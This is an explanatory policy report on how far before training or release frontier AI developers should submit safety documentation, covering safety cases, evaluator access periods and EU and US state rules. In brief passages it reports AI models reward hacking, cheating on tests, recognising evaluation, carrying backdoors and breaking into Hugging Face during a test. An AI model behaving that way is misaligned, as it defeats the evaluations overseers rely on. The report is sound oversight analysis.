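# How far in advance AI developers should submit safety documentation before training or releasing a frontier model

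## What a lead time is and what has to be reviewed

In AI regulation, a lead time is the minimum time a developer must wait after submitting safety documentation before starting the activity it covers, usually training or releasing a model. Lead times mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the capability of the best models existing at a given time. Safety documentation can be a short notice, a test report, or a full argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough to use.

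The practical question is how long before training or release a reviewer needs the documents. Several enacted laws set no lead time and require documents only by the day of release. United States federal policy has included periods of 30 days and, in a draft, 90 days. British law on offshore oil and gas installations sets six months.

These numbers are hard to compare without knowing what evidence existed when the developer filed, which depends on how far along the model was. Reviewing a finished test report in thirty days is a different job from reviewing a plan for a model that nobody has trained yet. The review period, meaning the time the reviewer has to examine the submission, may also be shorter than thirty days if the authority spends the first week checking that the file is complete.

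### The stages of a frontier model and the evidence at each

A frontier model passes through roughly six stages: planning, pre-training, reinforcement learning, internal deployment, limited release and public release. Companies divide the process differently. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses only three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), and according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next.

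During planning, the developer settles the size of the model, the data and the computing power. There is no model to test yet, so a reviewer has to look at forecasts and plans. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of voluntary practices, still recommended a risk assessment both at this point and before deployment, because a dangerous model can do harm without being released if someone steals or leaks it. The assessment could draw on the capabilities and effects of earlier models, expert forecasts, recent research and audits of the training data. A reviewer can also inspect security this early. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to better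 protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text by predicting what comes next. The developer saves versions of the model at particular points in training, called checkpoints, and can start to measure them. One measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. It is a weak guide to what the finished product will do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

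Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, often with code and other software tools, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Now there is behaviour to observe, including reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the intended task. Small runs can also provide evidence about a large one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards and the model's behaviour. Such evidence is better than a forecast, but it concerns a different run from the one awaiting approval.

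Internal deployment, in which a company's own staff use a model for practical work, can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents during internal use of a model built to work for long stretches on its own. The company paused that use, turned the observed failures into new adversarial tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This is a company's account of its own product, but the difficulty is general. A developer that files documentation before internal deployment will not have this evidence, but if it waits, the model will already be in use inside the company when it files.

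A limited release gives access to selected outsiders, and a public release opens the model to anyone, either through an interface the developer controls or as downloadable weights. After release, the developer continues to learn about the model's safety, for instance how often a safeguard holds, and users find new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests frontier models, finds that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after it.

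An early submission therefore leaves more room to change course but gives the reviewer less to examine. Changing the lead time doesn't remove this trade-off, although a developer can reduce it by submitting documentation in instalments.

### The safety case

The most demanding form of safety documentation is the safety case, which regulators of nuclear power, railways and offshore installations have long used. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where people will use it. Besides presenting good test results, the developer has to explain why they are enough, and the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

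Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, including which model it covers, with which safeguards, who can use the model and for how long. The objectives are the claims the developer must establish, such as that a risk stays below some threshold. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports those smaller claims and can include test results, expert judgements or records of how the company trained the model.

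Their own illustration runs as follows.

- **Claim:** the model does not pose unacceptable risk, where unacceptable means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
- **Argument:** the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries, because it stays below a set of capability red lines.
- **Evidence:** an evaluation report with its methods and the test script, a report from external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), the results of the expert consultation that set the red lines, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's capabilities.

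The paper does not claim that a case built like this would be sound, but the structure does show what a reviewer has to do. The reviewer has to check whether the smaller claims together establish the objective. They also have to judge how strong the evidence is and repeat some of the tests, which requires access to the model as well as the paperwork. The reading alone could be substantial. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety-case arguments, expects that a full one "could easily be hundreds of pages long".

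The example rests on an inability argument, the kind for which developers have the most established methods. Buhl and colleagues expected that this argument would stop working for more capable models, and that developers would then have to argue that safeguards contain the model or that the model reliably refrains from harm. In 2024 they knew of no well-established way to support such arguments. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, and a developer can hardly argue cyber inability for such a model. Reviewers of such models have to assess the harder arguments, so they will probably need more time than reviews of earlier, weaker models took.

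Buhl and colleagues advise developers to sketch the safety case and start gathering documentation when they plan a new training run, build the case up during development, and keep updating it after deployment, both at intervals and whenever something relevant changes. They note that nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts during licensing. A reviewer who has followed the drafts finds fewer surprises in the final version, so early contact may replace some of the formal lead time.

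It is less clear whether safety cases suit the period before training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, and Buhl and colleagues also take deployment as their main example. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to training. The company believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", thereby admitting that the present documents fall short of one. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment.

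There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that have used them for decades, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Critics say safety cases create false assurance, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Buhl and colleagues conclude from other industries that safety cases depend heavily on a capable review body, since errors and confirmation bias otherwise go unnoticed. If they are right, a long lead time helps little when the reviewer is understaffed.

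### Notification, waiting period and consent

What the authority may do with the documents matters as much as when it gets them. Under notification, the developer tells the authority about an activity and need not wait for an answer. Buhl and colleagues describe a version in which developers must submit safety cases when they deploy, but the regulator cannot penalise or restrict the deployment. The regulator would gain experience in reading safety cases and learn about current practice. A notification rule can still set a lead time by requiring notice a certain number of days before the activity.

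Consent is the strictest arrangement. The activity may not begin until the authority explicitly permits it. Buhl and colleagues cite regimes for nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railway operators in which the regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence.

A waiting period lies between the two. The developer submits its documentation, a fixed time passes, and the activity may then begin unless the authority has objected. If the authority stays silent, whether because it is satisfied or because it is overworked, the developer may go ahead, whereas under consent it would have to keep waiting. This conflicts with the reasoning behind a safety case, under which a system is presumed unsafe until someone has been persuaded otherwise. If a legislator requires safety cases but attaches a waiting period to them, the burden of persuasion is on the developer only until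 the period ends, and then shifts to the authority.

### Five choices that define a lead time

Two rules with the same number of days can still work very differently. They may differ in which event triggers them, when the clock starts, whether it can be stopped, what happens by default when time runs out, and how they treat changes to the model after submission.

The triggering event is the activity a developer may not begin until the lead time has passed. Public release is the easiest trigger to observe, but harm can occur before it, and recent proposals have moved the trigger earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out principles for legislation in November 2026 that include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. A trigger can also depend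 on capability. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal policy on severe risks, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a defined capability threshold.

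A capability trigger is tied to the source of the risk, but it requires a measurement that outsiders can trust. OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other evaluations, but its published perplexity values come from internal code. InfoCom reports that third parties cannot verify these values and that values are hard to compare between laboratories. A developer could therefore cross the threshold without the authority knowing that a submission was due, a problem that a trigger based on the release date avoids.

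The event that triggers a waiting period can differ from the event that starts its clock. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which InfoCom says will run from the end of the model's training. The trigger here is the use of the model in research on future models, but the clock starts when training ends. Because the start isn't tied to the delivery of documents, a reviewer would have only one day with a safety report finished on day 13. Starting the clock on submission avoids this problem. Starting it only when the authority accepts the file as complete protects the reviewer further but creates uncertainty for the developer.

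A clock stop suspends the review period while the developer answers questions or supplies missing material. Suppose a reviewer with 30 days asks a question on day 20 and the answer takes 15 days. The review period would normally expire before the answer arrived. A clock stop would leave the reviewer ten days to consider it, and the developer would wait 45 days in all. Such exchanges are likely when someone reviews a safety case. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's procedure for training runs, in which a colleague writes a dissent identifying weaknesses in the safety case and the training team has to respond before senior leaders review it. An outside reviewer would presumably raise objections too, so a rule has to specify whether the time spent answering them counts toward the review period.

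The default outcome is what happens if the authority has not decided by its deadline. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which was still early and private as of November 2026, strongly favours permission. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The department would have to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. If the department does nothing, the release proceeds. OpenAI's internal procedure favours refusal, since each of the senior leaders who review a safety case can veto the run. The comparison is imperfect because a company can overrule or rewrite its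 own procedure but not a statute.

Changes after submission are a bigger problem for AI than for an oil platform, because developers keep training and adjusting a model up to and after its release. If a developer documents one checkpoint and releases a later one, the reviewer has examined a different model. The UK government suggested a new risk assessment after fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or other substantial changes, such as giving a model access to tools. OpenAI's guidelines also require a plan for pausing every affected training run when a new problem, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the safety case. A rule that restarted the lead time at every change would push developers to freeze their models early and delay fixes, including safety fixes, while a rule that ignored changes would let the documents become outdated. Buhl and colleagues sketch a compromise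 in which the safety case includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for a stated amount of further training. The developer must prepare a new case once the model has used up that margin.

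## How long external evaluators have had before release

Developers already let some outside evaluators test frontier models before release, and the two usually agree on the length of access separately for each model. These periods give some idea of what a reviewer can finish in a given number of days and what they have to leave out.

External evaluators are bodies outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. Some belong to governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has been building a testing team since November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the team as one of the largest in the world. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), tests models under agreements with the developers. Among private evaluators, METR concentrates on what models can do on their own, Apollo Research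 on deceptive behaviour and SecureBio on biological risks.

Access has been irregular from the start. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seems to have had no special access for a while afterward.

### The recorded access periods

A Substack post by miclchen, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. Most come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, and the rest come from METR's own reports. Miclchen researched the list with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it, and advises anyone who needs verified figures to consult the originals. The table below uses this second-hand list,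 with a dash where it gives no exact date.

| Model | Evaluator | Access or testing began | Release | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | METR | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 12 days |
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | – | February 2025 | most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | – | February 2025 | 7 days |
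| o3 and o4-mini | METR | – | April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | November 2025 | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 8 days |
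| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | – | 24 November 2025 | one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | – | 5 February 2026 | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | – | 5 February 2026 | one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | April 2026 | 8 days |

In nine of the fourteen rows, the evaluator had about a week or less. METR had the four longest periods, all with OpenAI models. Its time grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had about a week with two Claude models in late 2025 and three working days with the next one. That is too few cases to establish a trend. The list ends in April 2026. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers complained of getting far less time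 than before, sometimes days instead of weeks, though they gave no figures for particular models.

Some earlier periods look much longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. Red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its release. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the two OpenAI figures cover whole programmes, and nobody has disclosed how long any one expert had access, so they can't be compared with the rows in the table.

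The dates in the table also overstate the working time. UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week for the evaluation itself. Anthropic described the arrangement as made at "fairly short notice". METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before the release. It is also unclear whether developers and evaluators count time in the same units. OpenAI's figure of 15 days for o3 and o4-mini matches METR's figure of three weeks if OpenAI was counting working days, but neither explains its figure.

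The data has larger gaps. The list includes only models with a disclosed period, all from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and miclchen warns that these may not be representative. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers eight developers, including Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies that each have a frontier model, and compares their practices with the EU's standard. A company may be missing from miclchen's list because it allowed no outside testing, or because it allowed some and published no dates.

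The evaluators also did not necessarily test the version that the public later received. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Someone has to check whether such results still hold for the released model, and evaluators can't do that once their access has ended.

### Where the time goes

Before an evaluation begins, the evaluator needs accounts, and the two sides may need a non-disclosure agreement, rules on what the evaluator may do with the model, and a secure way to exchange files. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards and a dedicated contact on the developer's staff would shorten these negotiations. Evaluators also need time to prepare containment, because hacking tests in a poorly sealed environment can cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke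 into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A poor score may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the testers used weak prompts, gave it the wrong tools or ran into its trained refusals. Evaluators try to rule out the second explanation by improving the prompts and supporting software and, where the developer permits it, by using a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Evaluators can run public benchmarks and familiar attacks in that time, but they usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat a failed test.

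This matters more now that many frontier models score so highly on routine cyber tests that the results no longer distinguish them. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where governments also bid. No evaluator could do that between receiving a model on Monday and reporting on Friday, so the tests have to be ready before the access period begins.

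Running the tests also takes time, and how long depends on the capacity the developer provides. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, each attempt takes the model five hours, and the evaluator wants five attempts at each task to get a stable average. That makes 2,500 hours of running time. With 20 attempts in parallel, the suite finishes in a little over five days, but with four in parallel it needs 26 days. Evaluators told Axios that they often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage caps. A developer could meet a generous lead-time requirement and still make a thorough evaluation impossible by providing too little capacity.

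Safeguards need separate tests, since a dangerous capability matters less if the released product reliably blocks it. Testers look for jailbreaks and check the classifiers, smaller models that screen inputs and outputs. US CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of this adversarial testing. Microsoft had more than 70 experts test GPT-5's safeguards for several weeks, but it was OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly independent. Testers can only finish this work when the safeguards are close to their final form, so starting early helps less than it does with capability tests.

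The evaluators then have to read the records of the runs, because a software bug or an unnoticed refusal can lower a model's score and cheating can raise it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and are learning to recognise when someone is testing them. An evaluator who suspects either behaviour will want to change the set-up and rerun the test.

Finally, evaluators' access needs to end early enough for the developer to act on what they find. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. If UK AISI's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 were consecutive, they ended on 20 November, four days before launch. Four to six days may be enough to correct an error in a report or adjust a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

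### Why Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint. Apollo has indicated that it spent less time than that on testing. It decided against giving any formal assessment "at this stage", according to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes, because the experiments it would have needed did not yet exist. Apollo expected that developing them "would have taken a significant amount of time".

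Apollo had already used tests for deception on earlier models. Those tests probably no longer sufficed because of a problem Apollo had raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months before. That model showed low rates of deception in the tests, but Charnock and colleagues recount that Apollo was concerned it might have recognised that it was being tested. A low rate could therefore mean that the model is honest, or that it behaves well because it suspects someone is watching. To tell which, an evaluator needs new experiments, such as scenarios that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use. The evaluator has to write these scenarios and also show that the model took them for ordinary use.

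Apollo arguably informed readers better by declining to run its old tests and publish the scores, since readers might well have taken a low deception rate as a sign of safety. UK AISI tested the same model in three working days, and US CAISI tested it in one week. Short periods are evidently workable for some questions, most plausibly those the evaluator already has a trusted method for answering.

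The model's release did not depend on Apollo's verdict. A regulator in Apollo's position would have gained little from a statutory waiting period, because it would have reached the deadline with no finding to support an objection. Only a rule requiring the regulator's consent would have delayed the release until the experiments were ready, and nobody has published an estimate of how long preparing them would have taken. If Charnock and colleagues are right that three weeks is usually too short to design new methods, twelve days would not have been enough. But an evaluator can do much of the design work on an older model or an early checkpoint before the final access period starts.

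### The standard of 20 business days

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) gives the same length of time for a proper evaluation as AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for independent third-party evaluations. The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

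Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers the teams that evaluate models, including the developer's own staff. Developers who sign the Code commit to giving these teams enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their evaluations. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of a minimum that is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Appendix 3.5 extends the same commitment on access, information, time and other resources to independent external evaluators.

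So the Code sets a qualified benchmark of 20 business days for the work. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code "requires" this period, which overstates the text. The appendix also doesn't oblige a developer to hand over a finished model 20 business days before release, and it is separate from the Code's deadlines for reporting to the EU's AI Office. A signatory could justify a shorter period for a simple test that already exists. By the same reasoning, a new and difficult method, such as the one Apollo needed, could need longer.

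Appendix 3.5 lists two cases in which a developer may do without external evaluators. The first is a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with an acceptable level of risk. This exception applies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from negligible or immaterial differences), and the developer knows of no other change that materially increases the risk. Developers release flagship models because they score higher, so a new flagship will seldom qualify.

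The second exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators early and fails to find any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days, which is separate from the earlier 20-day figure. A developer who relies on this exception must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception allows for a possible shortage of competent evaluators, but it also means that a shortage alone does not delay a release.

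AEF-1 is aimed only at outside evaluators, and its wording is more cautious. The sentence miclchen quotes describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", which would not include a small update to an existing model. SecureBio says it follows AEF-1, and its eight days with GPT-5.5 did not necessarily breach the standard, because "often necessary" allows exceptions.

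Most of the disclosed periods are far shorter than 20 business days. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and five weekdays with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before launch day. SecureBio had at most six with GPT-5.5. METR came closest with GPT-5. There were exactly 20 weekdays between the day it received access and the day before release, although METR describes its evaluation as three weeks of work, or about 15 weekdays. This does not prove that any developer broke the Code, because another evaluator may have had a longer period that nobody disclosed, and the developer's own teams may have had months. The o1, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tests also took place before the Code existed.

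Developers have real reasons to resist a longer period. Charnock and colleagues note that staff have to supervise the evaluators, that the release may be delayed, and that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. A developer can keep working on the model during testing, then give the evaluator a second, shorter period with the final version. METR's and SecureBio's work on several checkpoints suggests that this is practical, provided the evaluator has enough time left to repeat the most important tests.

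The 20 business days in Appendix 3.4 cover only the time from the design of the tests to the analysis of the results. They don't include negotiating access, any background checks on evaluators who could reach the model's weights, or the developer's response to the findings. A law that gave evaluators exactly 20 business days before release would in practice leave them less than that for testing and analysis.

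### Testing a model and reviewing a document

All these periods measure access to a model, not how long a reviewer needs to read a safety case, which is a different task and may fall to different people. The *FMF Technical Report on Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm a developer's own evaluations or claims and as a source of independent methods and extra expertise. A reviewer can do some of the confirming from documents, but independent methods usually require access to the model.

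A document review can involve very little material. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI supplied an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could read it in a minute but had to take the company's word for it. Charnock and colleagues describe fuller disclosure, ranging from a description of the developer's test methods and sample sizes to complete evaluation reports, red-teaming transcripts and analyses of how well the safeguards work. With these, a reviewer can discover, for instance, that a developer reported only scores from tests with safeguards on, which makes the model look safer than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

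External evaluators have to divide their time between reading documentation and testing the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that extra documents lose much of their value when the evaluation period is short, because nobody has time to use them. With more time, the two tasks support each other, since evaluators can use the developer's own results to decide where to look and which experiments to skip. Deeper technical access can also save some time. For example, an evaluator who can see the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word needs fewer repeated runs to get a precise result. But evaluators also need time to learn how to use such access. Even extensive documentation won't reliably reveal a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

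A full safety case includes the external evaluators' results, so it can't be finalised until they finish testing. If the authority's review starts only then, the total lead time is the testing period plus the review period. Submitting the documentation in instalments, with the test results last, would let the two periods overlap. A rule that requires "documentation" 30 days before release leaves open whether external testing must be complete by that date.

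### Evaluators embedded in the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring third-party evaluators into their companies. If these evaluators follow a model through its development, a separate evaluation period just before release might seem less necessary.

There is a good argument for evaluating models earlier, since a pre-release period of any length comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal testing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI models, which can do harm before release, with cars and toys, which manufacturers test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, made a stronger version of the argument after the Hugging Face breach, which happened during the kind of test meant to precede release. In a post that Axios quotes, he wrote that "external deployment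 is just no longer the important barrier for harm" and that a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests.

Embedded evaluators would also save time just before release. They would already have accounts and security clearance, and could spend months building tests on early checkpoints, which Apollo had no opportunity to do for Claude Opus 4.6. They could also see what the developer changed after the last outside test and judge whether the results still hold for the released model. External evaluators currently have to trust the developer on this.

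But resident evaluators could not finish everything early. The last round of training may change the model's behaviour, and evaluators cannot attack the final safeguards until they are built. A small resident team is also unlikely to combine expertise in biology, hacking and deception, so specialists such as SecureBio would still need their own access. SecureBio keeps a set of test tasks private, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass, and it might hesitate to run them on the developer's systems. The EU Code partly addresses this concern by forbidding signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission.

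Embedded evaluators' independence is harder to secure. The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Someone who works inside the company, on its computers and with its permission, may not meet the operational part of that definition. Chan sees a similar weakness in the present system, where companies grant access voluntarily and evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. Embedding lets evaluators see more, but the company can still withdraw their access.

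Developers who admit evaluators early and keep them informed would probably have a shorter final period before release. A legislator could reward this by reducing their required lead time. The reduction would have to lapse if a company removed the evaluators or cut back their access, since the authority would then have fewer days to examine an unfamiliar model.

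## Laws that require documents by the day of release: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes test models before release because developers agree to let them. Several laws now require developers to produce safety documents, but the deadlines fall on the day of release or later. In the European Union, a developer that follows the official Code of Practice must give its safety report by launch day to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a report by the day they deploy a model, and no state agency has to receive it first. Under all four regimes, an authority may have no time to read about a new model before the public can use it.

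The table gives the position in November 2026.

| Regime | Legal status | Deadline for the report on a new model | Who receives it | Reports by calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding, Code voluntary, enforcement possible since 2 August 2026 | Launch day, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
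| California, SB 53 | In force | Day of deployment | The public | Internal-use risk, every three months or on the developer's own schedule |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Day of deployment | The public | Internal-use risk, every three months or on an agreed schedule |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 | Day of deployment | The public | Regular summaries of internal-use risk, plus an annual independent audit |

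### The European sequence

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers reserve computing power before a training run, so they can often tell long before release that a model will qualify, and the notice may be due while the model is still training. The developer must show that the model meets the threshold, but doesn't have to supply safety evidence and may continue training.

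The later deadlines come from the Code of Practice. CSET says signing it brings a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but according to the Code itself, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Developers that haven't signed must still comply with the Act, but they aren't bound by the Code's deadlines.

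Signatories first need a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks and how much risk it will accept. The text of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a signatory to have confirmed its Framework no later than four weeks after the Article 52 notice and "no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market", whichever comes first. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also gives the two-week deadline correctly, but the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* puts it two weeks after the model goes on the market.

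After a developer confirms its Framework, however, the European Commission's text allows another five business days before the AI Office must have access to it. A developer that confirmed its Framework exactly two weeks before launch could therefore deliver it one week before. The Code guarantees the AI Office no other reading time before launch, and the Framework covers the company's general methods. When the company launches its next model, the AI Office may already have the Framework and receive nothing new until launch day.

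The Safety and Security Model Report contains the evidence about a particular model and resembles a safety case. The developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must also supply all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must give the AI Office access to the report "by the time they place a model on the market".

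To make a launch easier, a signatory may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) after this deadline if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify going ahead and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique. It can omit the evaluation results, the samples, the description of the safeguards and the external evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may lack most of the evidence for the developer's conclusion for up to three weeks after launch.

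Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that a planned model will cross the threshold, uses every day the rules allow, and launches the model on 1 June. Ignoring public holidays, the dates would be:

- **15 March:** the Article 52 notice reaches the Commission.
- **12 April:** the developer confirms its Framework.
- **19 April:** the AI Office gets access to the Framework.
- **1 June:** the model goes on the market, and the AI Office receives the Model Report or an interim version.
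- **22 June:** the full Model Report arrives, if the developer used the permitted delay.

The AI Office would know about the model eleven weeks before launch and have the Framework six weeks before. It could use that time to prepare questions or arrange access for testers, but these deadlines would not entitle it to see any test results before 1 June.

Changes to a released model can leave a similar gap. If a deliberate change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, the developer must complete a new risk assessment and update the Model Report before offering the changed version. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the update. The same 15-day allowance can apply, so the public may have been using the new version for weeks before the AI Office sees the full report.

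The Code requires a signatory to carry out a full risk assessment before launch and to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The signatory sets its own criteria but must do so in advance. CSET points out that this stops a company from adjusting its tolerance to suit a launch. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" when they published it, but they did not explain how they chose the reporting deadlines.

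The Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, though developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's overview lists the powers as requests for information, access to models and recalls. A recall can work well for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off access, but it can do little about downloadable weights, because other people keep their copies. Developers don't need an answer from the AI Office before launch, so the model goes ahead by default.

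The AI Office would also need enough staff to make use of any extra reading time. In July 2025, the drafting chairs called for its safety unit to grow to 100 staff and wrote that its employees "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines". The chairs had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. But they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might capture hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. If the Commission doesn't, the staff will have to divide their time between the few frontier models and many far less advanced ones.

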